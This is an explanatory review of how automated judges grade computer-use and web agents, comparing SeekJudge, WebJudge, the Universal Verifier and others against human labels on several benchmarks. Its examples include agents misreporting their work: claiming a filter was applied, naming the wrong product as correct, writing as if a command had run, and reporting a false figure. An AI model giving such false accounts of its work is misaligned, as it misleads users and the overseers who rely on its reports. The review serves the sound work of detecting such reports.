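| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as done, when no earlier wrong action caused the failure | Error | −0.15 |

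The last column matters only when the judge supplies a reward for training. To test the judge against human labels, the researchers reduce the nine classes to two verdicts.

The same four roles can run on different models. In the large version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro does the seeking and Gemini 3.0 Flash does the analysis. The small version, SeekJudge-9B, uses one 9-billion-parameter model for all four roles. To train it, the researchers used an earlier DeepSeek model and Gemini to judge runs of 10,905 tasks, recorded each role's inputs and outputs, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate them.

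The results don't clearly show that every role helps. The researchers removed parts of the large version and used F1 to measure how well it still found errors. Without the questions and answers between Seek and Analyze, F1 fell from 45.7% to 38.7%. Removing Condense as well lowered it to 34.3%, but removing Ground instead of Condense gave 40.1%, slightly better than keeping both roles. This comparison gives no sign that knowing what the agent clicked on improved step verdicts, though that information should help.

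### Finding 500 errors among 5,634 steps

Wan and colleagues tested these judges on CUAStepBench, which they presented in July 2026. It has one run for each of 278 tasks in 177 applications. Of these runs, 98 are on Android, 75 on Windows, 43 on Ubuntu, 33 on macOS and 29 on the web. People labelled all 5,634 executed steps, about 20 per run, and only about 500 of the steps are errors.

The comparison includes two other judges: CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots in one prompt, and OS-Themis, which divides the work among several roles. Neither normally grades steps, so the researchers gave both of them SeekJudge's step prompt. Precision, recall and F1 here treat an error as the positive answer, and the last three columns are estimates that assume exactly 500 errors:

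| Judge (2026) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% | 215 | 225 | 90.9% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% | 165 | 205 | 90.4% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% | 155 | 155 | 91.1% |
| SeekJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 100 | 145 | 90.4% |
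| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 65 | 30 | 91.7% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% | 70 | 345 | 86.2% |
| Approving everything | – | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 91.1% |

Accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge from this table. SeekJudge-9B finds about 165 errors, misses about 335 and raises about 205 false alarms, so its accuracy is lower than that of a judge that approves everything. The most accurate judge in the table, CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B, misses seven out of eight errors.

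This happens because each correct flag adds one right answer compared with approving every step, and each false alarm removes one. A judge is therefore more accurate than approving everything only if more than half of its flags are correct. That is hard to achieve when errors are rare, and it has little to do with how useful the judge is.

A developer could save time by using SeekJudge-9B to choose which steps to check by hand. It flags about 370 steps, or 7% of the total, and nearly half of those are errors, while only 9% of all steps are. But a user who relied on it to catch errors would miss two out of three.

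SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini have nearly the same F1. Their recall differs by 2.5 points, but this is not clear evidence that either has better recall, because the margin of error would be about 4 points even if each step were independent. SeekJudge-9B has the advantage of being a small open model that costs less to run. It also does much better than the same framework with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, although part of that gain may come from its newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B.

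These F1 scores are not directly comparable with those for whole runs. SeekJudge-9B has an F1 of 74.2% for whole runs on the same benchmark, but that score treats success as the positive class, and successes make up a far larger share of runs than errors do of steps. The step score treats errors as the positive class, so the thousands of routine steps that the judge correctly accepts do not raise it.

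### What the labels leave out

Some of the false alarms may come from how the researchers convert classes into verdicts. A "meaningless" step, by definition, repeats something for no later benefit, but under the human annotators' rule, a step with no bad consequences isn't an error. SeekJudge would therefore get a false alarm for correctly identifying a harmless repetition. Wan and colleagues describe their conversion as an approximation, and the published scores don't show how many false alarms this mismatch causes.

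The same rule makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a judge detects ineffective actions. If an agent clicks an inactive button once and then finds another way, the human label is "correct". SeekJudge would probably label the click neutral or off path, which also counts as correct. A judge that treated the click as successful would get the same mark as one that detected the failure. *CUARewardBench* has a similar gap because its annotators mostly left out redundant steps.

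The choice of tasks is another limitation. To find hard cases, the researchers ran their own pipeline on more than 300 candidates and kept those where it had little confidence in either success or failure. This makes the benchmark harder for SeekJudge by removing runs that the pipeline judged confidently and correctly, but easier by removing runs that it judged confidently and wrongly. Nobody knows which effect is larger for step verdicts. For whole runs, the selection doesn't seem to have created SeekJudge's lead, because SeekJudge-9B beats CUAJudge by 14.0 points of F1 on the web runs of AgentRewardBench, which the researchers didn't select, compared with 5.7 on their own benchmark.

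The researchers also removed cases that repeated an error already in the set and balanced the rest across error types. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often each type occurs in normal use, and its overall error rate of about 9% may not be typical either.

The step labels have been checked less than the verdicts on whole runs. The same annotator checked each label twice. The researchers then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use GPT-5.5 to look for suspicious labels. It flagged 51, and two annotators reviewed them, corrected 12 and dropped 7 cases that they couldn't settle. The paper gives the 12 corrections as 4.3% of the benchmark, which matches 12 out of 278 runs, so the audit seems to have covered the verdicts on runs and not the individual steps. Codex is also one of the judges compared on whole runs, although in the audit it could only flag labels, not change them.

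An independent expert who saw the same material as the judges agreed with the final verdict on 80.9% of runs. There is no such figure for steps, so it's impossible to say how many of the 500 error labels a second person would disagree with. If the number is high, no judge could get close to an F1 of 100%, and 45.7% might be a better result than it looks.

### Why another check found 90% agreement

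Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, report a much more encouraging result. They generated training data for agents by letting agents make mistakes and recover from them, and needed a way to remove bad steps from the recordings. For this they used two critics, both prompted models, and compared them with human experts on 200 randomly chosen steps:

| Critic (2026) | What it sees | What it decides | Agreement | F1 |
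|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress critic | The task, the history, the current screen and the proposed action | Is the action possible here, and is it likely to help? | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Action critic | The action, the screens before and after it, and a summary of the change | Did the action do what the agent intended? | 90.6% | 90.4% |

Agreement here is plain accuracy, the measure that made blanket approval look so good on CUAStepBench. Bu and colleagues don't state how many of the 200 steps were wrong, but the two figures together allow an estimate. Let e be the share of steps on which the critic and the experts disagree, and TP the share that both put in the positive class. Then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + e), which rearranges to

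TP = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For the action critic, e is 0.094 and F1 is 0.904, so TP is about 0.44. The experts' positive class therefore makes up between 44% and 54% of the sample, depending on how many of the disagreements are false negatives. The same calculation for the progress critic gives 44% to 56%. Right and wrong steps were therefore about equally common, and the critics did far better than approving every step would have. This assumes that F1 was computed for a single class. If it is an average over both classes, weighted by class size, it would be close to the accuracy whatever the class balance and couldn't be used to estimate that balance.

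With 200 steps and one label each, agreement should be a multiple of 0.5%, but the reported figures are 88.7% and 90.6%. The researchers may have averaged over several annotators or left some steps out.

If the sample was balanced and the action critic is equally accurate on right and wrong steps, at 90.6%, it would find about 453 of the 500 errors among CUAStepBench's 5,634 steps and raise about 480 false alarms. Its precision would be 48% and its F1 about 63%. The fact that only 9% of steps are errors would therefore explain a large part of the difference between 90% and SeekJudge's 38% to 46%, but not all of it. On a balanced sample, SeekJudge-9B would be right on only about 65% of steps.

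The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of runs and from the question, which is much easier for the action critic. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to save a report on the desktop. It types a command that saves the report in the current folder, which is the user's home folder, and presses Enter. Both actions work as the agent intended, so the action critic should pass them. On CUAStepBench, typing that command would be an error because it puts the file in the wrong place.

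The progress critic might catch this one, since it also considers the task, but it doesn't see what happens next. Bu and colleagues had annotators examine 300 failed runs and mark the earliest point when each mistake became recognisable. Some were recognisable at once, but many only after several more steps. A critic that looks at one step at a time can easily miss these delayed mistakes, which a label based on the whole run will include. CUAStepBench also deliberately includes runs whose outcome is hard to determine, whereas the 200 steps were a random sample.

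The two results are therefore compatible. A model may be good at telling whether a click worked but bad at finding the click that ruined the task. Nobody has published a test of both kinds of judge on the same steps, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

### Recording what each step did

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, and on some websites researchers can do without them. WebStep (2026), by Chung and colleagues, consists of 1,800 tasks on ten websites that they built to log every change of state. This state includes where the agent is on the site and which details of each item it has seen. The log groups small actions into meaningful ones, so typing and submitting a query counts as one search.

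Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task can show where the failed run went wrong. The researchers find the last state that both runs reached and look at what each agent did next. The failing agent may have taken a different path, continued when it should have finished, or finished too early. When it took a different path, the most common first move for each of the six agents was to open an item's page, in 33% to 79% of such cases. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B also went wrong by using a filter in 31% of cases.

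The record shows exactly where the failed run separated from the successful one, but someone still has to decide whether that step was the error. The agent might have switched to a route that would have worked just as well, then failed for some other reason.

The record also gives limited information about wasted actions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 35.0 actions and 14.0 meaningful changes per task, while Anthropic's agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 14.3 actions and 9.3 changes. Some of UI-TARS's extra actions were probably useless, but others were necessary parts of a larger action, such as clicking on a search box before typing. If an agent types a query and never submits it, the record contains no search. Chung and colleagues therefore measure whether an agent used a type of action that the task required, not whether each attempt had its intended effect.

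Even the success rates need careful interpretation. Some agents, such as Fara-7B, found the right item but never took the final action. The researchers count such a run as a success if the agent had gathered enough information to act. That is reasonable for measuring how well an agent searches, but a task can then count as complete even if the agent never placed the order or sent the message.

These ten sites record which page an agent opened and what it added to a cart, so a judge isn't needed to find that out. A judge is still needed on live websites, which have no such record, and for requests vaguer than WebStep's, each of which fits exactly one item. The record also can't show whether the user would have wanted a particular change. But researchers could use it as a good test for judges by asking a judge what each action changed, including clicks that changed nothing, and comparing its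 answers with the record. Chung and colleagues used their records only to compare agents.

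## Trajectory judges compared with experts and rule-based checks

In 2024, Pan and colleagues tested four judges on a GPT-4 agent's WebArena runs. According to Lù and colleagues, the best judge agreed with the benchmark's rule-based checks 80.6% of the time. This measure treats the rules as correct, so a judge was marked wrong for accepting a correct answer that a rule had wrongly rejected. Lù and colleagues avoided this problem in AgentRewardBench by having experts label every run, so they could measure the errors of both judges and rules against the expert labels.

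### What the experts labelled

The 1,302 runs come from 351 tasks in five existing benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks also depend on images), AssistantBench (which uses live websites), WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++. Four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.3-70B, attempted the tasks. The Llama agent was not tested on VisualWebArena because Llama can't read images.

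Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed. A second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time. Those runs make up less than a tenth of the data, so agreement on the rest could differ.

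Lù and colleagues compared several judge designs. Their own takes the agent's actions and reasoning, plus either the accessibility tree or a screenshot of the final page, and answers the experts' questions in a single reply. Pan's judge, which they ran on GPT-4o, works in much the same way. NNetNav's judge takes a summary of how the page changed at each step and rates the run from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as success.

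The published percentages fit a test set of 1,106 runs, of which 295 were successful. That makes it possible to work out the counts:

| Judge or check (2025) | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted (of 295) | Failures accepted (of 811) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 165 | 32 | 162 |
| GPT-4o, with final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 245 | 106 | 156 |
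| Pan's judge, GPT-4o with final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 211 | 101 | 185 |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% | 243 | 220 | 272 |

GPT-4o had the highest precision of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested. It made almost as many mistakes as the rule-based checks, but most of its mistakes were accepting bad runs (106 of 156), while the rules mostly rejected good ones (130 of 162). The better choice depends on how the verdicts are used. A developer who trains an agent on accepted runs would get 245 good examples and 106 bad ones from GPT-4o, or 165 good ones and 32 bad ones from the rules.

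### Why rules reject good runs

One WebArena task is the question "What's the closest national park to the largest city in Maine?" An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule-based check accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it marked the run as a failure, even though the answer would have satisfied any user.

The share of successful runs that the rules recognised varied by benchmark: 34 of 37 on WorkArena, 64 of 119 on WebArena and 20 of 52 on WorkArena++. Their precision on AssistantBench was 25%, but they accepted only four runs there, so this figure means little.

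Rules also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated reference solution. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks who runs a company, where the rule will reject the right answer after a new chief executive is appointed until somebody updates it. They note that a rule that reads an application's internal data can also stop working when the application changes version. They add that no rule can decide whether an agent has drawn a good picture.

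### Why a judge's precision varies

GPT-4o accepted failed runs at similar rates on WorkArena (2 of 27, or 7.4%) and the harder WorkArena++ (17 of 296, or 5.7%). Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, because the agents succeeded in more than half of their WorkArena runs but only 15% of their WorkArena++ runs. False successes therefore made up a larger share of the runs GPT-4o accepted on WorkArena++.

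The overall precision of 70% therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same error rates, GPT-4o's precision would be about 90% for an agent that completes 60% of its tasks, and about 41% for one that completes 10%. Using a judge to collect training data is riskier with a weak agent, because false successes will make up a larger share of the accepted runs.

Showing the judge more of the final page improved its precision only slightly. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 60.7% when it was given only the agent's actions and reasoning, 64.5% with the final screenshot added, and 62.1% with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree added. The judge seems to have based most of its verdicts on the agent's own account of what it had done.

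### Overstating and understating success

An agent's published success rate depends on who or what does the grading. These are the results on WebArena:

| Agent (2025) | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success and the rules understated it, but the size of the error varied by agent. The judge's score was 19 points too high for Qwen and 8 points too high for GPT-4o, while the rule-based score was 4 points too low for Qwen and 17 points too low for GPT-4o. As a result, both methods ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts had GPT-4o ahead by 9 points.

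Over all five benchmarks, the judge ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts. Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under the official rule-based checks (19.5% against 16.3%), but the experts scored GPT-4o higher (31.3% against 22.3%).

On WorkArena++, the judge underestimated the GPT-4o agent's success rate, giving it 11.5% compared with the experts' 18.4%. Overall, it overrated the Qwen agent by more than twice as many percentage points as the GPT-4o agent, so these results show no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own model as a judge.

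### WebJudge and SeekJudge

Pan's judge sees only the last screen, so it can miss a filter that the agent set, or forgot to set, ten steps earlier. Another early judge, which its developers built for the WebVoyager benchmark, reads all the screenshots of a run, up to a limit, and the agent's final answer. This can be too much for a model to read carefully, and the final answer may claim things that never happened. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid both problems. It works in three steps:

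1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only those at or above a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

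WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer. To test it, Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the 300 live-website tasks in their Online-Mind2Web benchmark and had at least two people label each run. WebJudge agreed with these labels 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With o4-mini, the WebVoyager judge agreed 78.7% of the time and Pan's judge 79.5%. Always guessing the more common outcome for each agent would have agreed about 67% of the time.

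Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict can depend on the model it runs on. Averaged over the six agents, people counted 39% of runs as successful, while WebJudge counted 47% with GPT-4o and 35% with o4-mini.

WebJudge's precision and recall follow from the agreement rates and success rates. With o4-mini, its verdicts differed from human judgments on 14.3% of runs, and the agent success rate it reported was 3.8 points too low. Therefore, about 5.3% of all runs were failures it marked as successes, and about 9.1% were successes it marked as failures, which gives a precision of 85% and a recall of 77%.

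On AgentRewardBench, the same judge was much stricter. The table compares it with later judges on the same data, again assuming 295 successes:

| Judge or check | Precision | Recall | F1 | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% | 165 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, with final accessibility tree (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 245 | 106 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini (2025) | 82.0% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 141 | 31 |
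| WebJudge-7B, with o4-mini (2025) | 75.7% | 58.0% | 65.6% | 171 | 55 |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini (2026) | 75.2% | 53.6% | 62.6% | 158 | 52 |
| SeekJudge-9B (2026) | 74.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% | about 234 | about 81 |

WebJudge with o4-mini was the first judge to come close to the precision of the rules, but it did so by rejecting more than half of the successful runs. It accepted about as many failed runs as the rules did, and 24 fewer successful ones. Xue and colleagues call o4-mini "overly conservative" on this data. On the three benchmarks for which they compared success rates, its estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the rules. WebJudge with GPT-4o had lower precision, but its estimates differed by only 5.9 points.

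In WebJudge-7B, a small trained model selects the screenshots and o4-mini still makes the final decision. This cuts calls to o4-mini to two per run, however long the run is.

SeekJudge-9B has the highest F1 in the table, 9.5 points above the rules and 0.7 points above the previous year's GPT-4o judge. Wan and colleagues emphasise the gap with the rules and leave GPT-4o out of their comparison. The lead over GPT-4o is doubtful, because they used labels from AgentRewardBench to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's scores into a verdict. On runs left out of the fit, SeekJudge's F1 was 75.9%, the same as GPT-4o's.

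SeekJudge has advantages besides its low cost. It accepted about 25 fewer failures than GPT-4o. It also gives each run a score instead of a yes or no, so a developer can choose how strict it should be. When set to accept the same share of failures as CUAJudge, it recognises 70% of the successes, compared with CUAJudge's 54%.

### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research presented a more elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier, in April 2026. It starts by writing a rubric from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. In an earlier version, one model wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

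The researchers put much of their work into the rubric, which they informally estimate accounts for about half of the improvement in agreement with people. One common fault was adding requirements the user had never mentioned. In one task, the user asked for a concert in Nashville and some songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket details and links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

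Another fault was punishing the same mistake twice. One agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth, but it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The Universal Verifier takes off points for the wrong name but not for the net worth, since the agent looked that up correctly for the person it had chosen.

The judge then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. WebJudge instead makes one selection for the whole task. If a run has ten screenshots of finding a product review and three of buying the product, a single selection could easily leave out the purchase.

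Next, the judge scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a false claim. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract on its screen was 2.8%. In a separate pass, the judge looks for side effects that the rubric didn't cover. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the whole procedure takes about 65 model calls.

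The judge then grades process and outcome. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply. The agent loses points only for failures it could have avoided, such as picking the wrong product or giving up after one attempt, and not for CAPTCHAs or sold-out items. The outcome grade is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

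Take the customer who wants to return the lamp but keep the kettle. The points here are invented:

| Criterion | Points available | The shop's server is down, and the agent reports this | The agent returns the kettle too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Select only the lamp | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Submit the return | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Process score | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Outcome | | Failure | Failure |

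Both runs fail the user, but only the second contains a mistake that the agent's developer could fix. When the researchers need a yes-or-no verdict on the process, they count a score of 0.8 or higher as a success.

### Results on CUAVerifierBench

To test both grades, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, Microsoft's small web agent. In-house experts labelled the 140 runs in the internal dataset. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks, with at least two people labelling each run.

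The table shows agreement on the outcome. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects:

| Judge and model | Internal: kappa | False positives | False negatives | Browserbase: kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
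| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

In their abstract, Rosset and colleagues highlight false-positive rates "near zero" but don't mention that the Universal Verifier also rejects nearly a third of the successful runs. The rates they report for single runs of the judge imply 81 successes and 59 failures in the internal dataset. The judge accepts at most one or so of the 59 failures but rejects about 26 of the 81 successes. Like the rules in AgentRewardBench, it understates success. It would put the agent's success rate at about 40%, compared with the experts' 58%.

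The Browserbase figures imply only about 18 successes among the 106 runs. With a false-positive rate of 0.08, the judge accepts about 7 failures along with about 12 successes, so more than a third of the runs it accepts are failures. The same false-positive rate would give high precision only for an agent that succeeds more often.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its newer model, because moving the older judges to GPT-5.2 brought only modest gains. This is partly true. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge accepted fewer failures, but on the internal dataset its false-negative rate rose from 0.33 to 0.57 and its kappa fell. But for the WebVoyager judge, the new model closed about half of the gap to the Universal Verifier on the Browserbase runs, raising kappa from 0.13 to 0.36.

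With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53 on the internal dataset, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge using the same model. But the verifier's false-positive rate was 0.36. Its design improves agreement with people, but a near-zero false-positive rate seems to depend on both the design and a strict model.

The internal results are probably somewhat optimistic. The lead researcher developed the judge over 32 experiments and measured each version's agreement on the same 140 runs, so some of the prompts may fit those runs better than new ones. Kappa also ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, mostly because the model writes a different rubric each time.

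Older judges' agreement with people can change a lot on new data. WebVoyager reported a kappa of 0.70 for its GPT-4V judge on its own tasks. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs in Xue and colleagues' test but on only 64% of the Browserbase runs, even though both sets of tasks came from Online-Mind2Web. The two tests used different agents and different annotators, and it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

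### Annotators who changed their minds

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice. The first time, they saw the task, the run and the unscored rubric. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), including 31 that they changed from success to failure to match the Universal Verifier's verdict.

The kappa of 0.58 is based on the labels after this second look. In a separate comparison of the two stages, kappa was 0.39 against the first verdicts and 0.63 against the revised ones, while the false-negative rate fell from 0.62 to 0.35. The number of runs counted as successful fell from about 30 to about 17, so agreement improved largely because people had revised their verdicts towards the judge's.

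The Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other by plain agreement, but not by kappa, the measure that Rosset and colleagues use elsewhere. Before seeing the verifier's verdict, two annotators agreed with each other on 79.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. The verifier matched their combined first verdict on 79% of runs, but with a kappa of only 0.39.

The annotators may still have been right to change their minds, since a person can easily miss real mistakes in a long run. One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator passed the agent because it had set all the filters correctly, then learned from the judge's reasons that a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user.

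But people also tend to defer to a confident explanation, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. A useful control would show some annotators a well-written but wrong verdict and count how many accept it. The revised labels also give the Universal Verifier an unfair advantage over WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge, since the annotators never saw those judges' reasons. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the older judges compare with the annotators' first verdicts.

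Judges disagree enough to change how capable web agents appear. Fara-7B's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. If the Universal Verifier had the same error rates on WebVoyager as on the internal dataset, the true success rate would be about 55%.

### How firm is the human standard?

Rosset and colleagues also had an expert review 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successful. The expert considered 8 of them failures. In one of these, the user wanted the item that showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item that showed a phone screenshot.

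With a sample of 30, the true share of disputed successes could be from about 14% to 44%. Some disputes may come from the two studies' different definitions of success, for example in how they treat side effects, rather than from carelessness. The reviewer knew that the original annotators had called all 30 runs successes, and didn't look at any runs they had called failures.

Disputes on this scale would affect how the judges' scores should be interpreted. If 27% of the 295 successes in the test set were really failures, a judge that followed the stricter guidelines perfectly would accept only about 215 of them, for a recall of 73%. WebJudge's recall of 47.8% would then understate its accuracy, because it would have been right to reject some of those successes. It would also be hard to tell whether SeekJudge, at 79.2%, is better at recognising success or just closer to the more generous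 annotators.

Rule-based labels are also open to dispute. OmniGUIRewardBench is a set of about 1,000 runs whose success labels come from rule-based checks. Wan and colleagues ran a Codex-based judge on all of them, and it disagreed with the rules on 71. A person then reviewed those 71 runs without knowing which verdict came from the judge, and sided with the judge 48 times and with the rules 23 times.

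If the reviewer was right, Codex was correct in about two-thirds of its disagreements with the rules, and at least 48 of the benchmark's labels, or about 5%, are wrong. AgentRewardBench's experts disagreed with its rules far more often, on about 15% of runs, which suggests that the quality of rules varies a lot between benchmarks. Codex can investigate a run over many calls and costs roughly a hundred times as much as SeekJudge-9B, so the result is weak evidence about cheaper judges. Codex and the rules agreed on the remaining 930 or so runs, and nobody checked whether they had made the same mistake.

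## Why judges accept actions that achieved nothing

An ineffective action looks reasonable but does not change the state in the way the task needs. If a judge assumes that it worked, it can accept a failed run, which is a false success. Lù and colleagues looked through the mistakes of their GPT-4o judge from 2025 and describe four runs that it should have rejected:

| The user's request | What the agent did | What would have exposed the failure |
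|---|---|---|
| Apply a search filter that includes a unique ID | Tried several times without success, then wrote that it had applied the filter | The results page, which had no filter |
| Open the product in the second row, second column | Opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one | The page before the click |
| Buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box | Put the right cereal in the cart and stopped | The list of actions, which contains no purchase |
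| Give the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh | Found the time, then reported that the task was impossible | The agent's last action |

Only the filter attempts had no effect. The click on the product grid opened a page, though the wrong one, and the cereal did reach the cart.

A better view of the screen would help with the filter and the grid, where the judge relied on the agent's false account. It would do little for the cereal or the driving time, where the judge already had the evidence in text but failed to check it against the instruction.

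### Noticing that an agent is going in circles

AgentRewardBench also includes expert labels for runs in which the agent looped through actions without making progress, such as by clicking a disabled button again and again. Loops should be the easiest ineffective actions to detect, because they show up in the list of actions. In 2025, judges based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 found 92% to 97% of the loops, with about 80% precision.

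GPT-4o-mini did much worse, and its results depended on what it received besides the agent's actions and reasoning:

| Extra input for GPT-4o-mini (2025) | Precision on loops | Recall on loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 59.1% |
| Final accessibility tree | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| Final screenshot | 92.3% | 18.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 16.8% |

Without the final page, the model flagged about 76 runs for every 100 that contained a loop. With a screenshot of that page, it flagged about 20. A single screenshot can't show a loop, so one explanation is that the image drew the model's attention away from the list of actions. But its precision went up, which suggests that it also needed stronger evidence before flagging anything. It reported fewer side effects with the screenshot too, perhaps because a tidy final page makes the whole run look better than it was.

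Missing loops seems to be a weakness of smaller or weaker models. GPT-4o found 96.9% of loops when given the final accessibility tree and 96.2% when given the screenshot. But it accepted the failed runs in the table above, so a judge that notices loops can still miss that a task is unfinished.

### How often judges accept a failed run

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 general-purpose models as judges. Its benchmark, published in July, has 1,019 new agent runs of up to 100 steps each on live and self-hosted websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. The agents used Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, and they succeeded in 440 runs and failed in 579.

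Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements together. The annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs. The researchers report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.797. This looks too high, because pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of runs on average, which for yes-or-no labels gives an ordinary alpha of at most 0.67.

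Each judge received the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. The prompt included a warning that the agent's account might contain false claims of success. It also included the annotators' rule that a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent guessed it without checking.

A subset of 284 runs, called OSReward-Hard, consists mostly of runs on which the annotators had disagreed. The published percentages imply that 198 of these are failures. It is therefore possible to estimate how often each judge accepted the other 381 failures:

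| Judge (2026) | All failures accepted | Hard failures accepted | Other failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 30.3% | about 1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 32.3% | about 2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 22.7% | about 0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 54.5% | about 2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 82.8% | about 4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 98.5% | about 30% | 0.2% |
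| Average of all 27 judges | 23% | 59% | about 5% | 7% |

Most judges accept too many failed runs, but these errors are concentrated in the runs that people also found hard. GPT-4o accepted more than four-fifths of the hard failed runs and very few of the other failed runs. Some hard runs may be debatable, although senior reviewers rechecked all of them and corrected 18 labels. Claude Opus 4.8 was 69.7% accurate on the hard subset, the same as a judge that rejected every run.

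GPT-5.2 is an exception. It accepted fewer failures than any other model but rejected more than a quarter of the successes. The Universal Verifier, which also runs on GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern in its own tests, so part of its strictness probably comes from the model rather than the verifier's design.

Sun and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' mistakes by type, then checked the results by hand. In about two-thirds of all mistakes, and at least 48% of each judge's, the judge accepted an incomplete task. In one such case, the task required the command "git status", but the agent only wrote as if it had run it. In another, a plausible spreadsheet formula returned zero even though the source data visibly wasn't zero.

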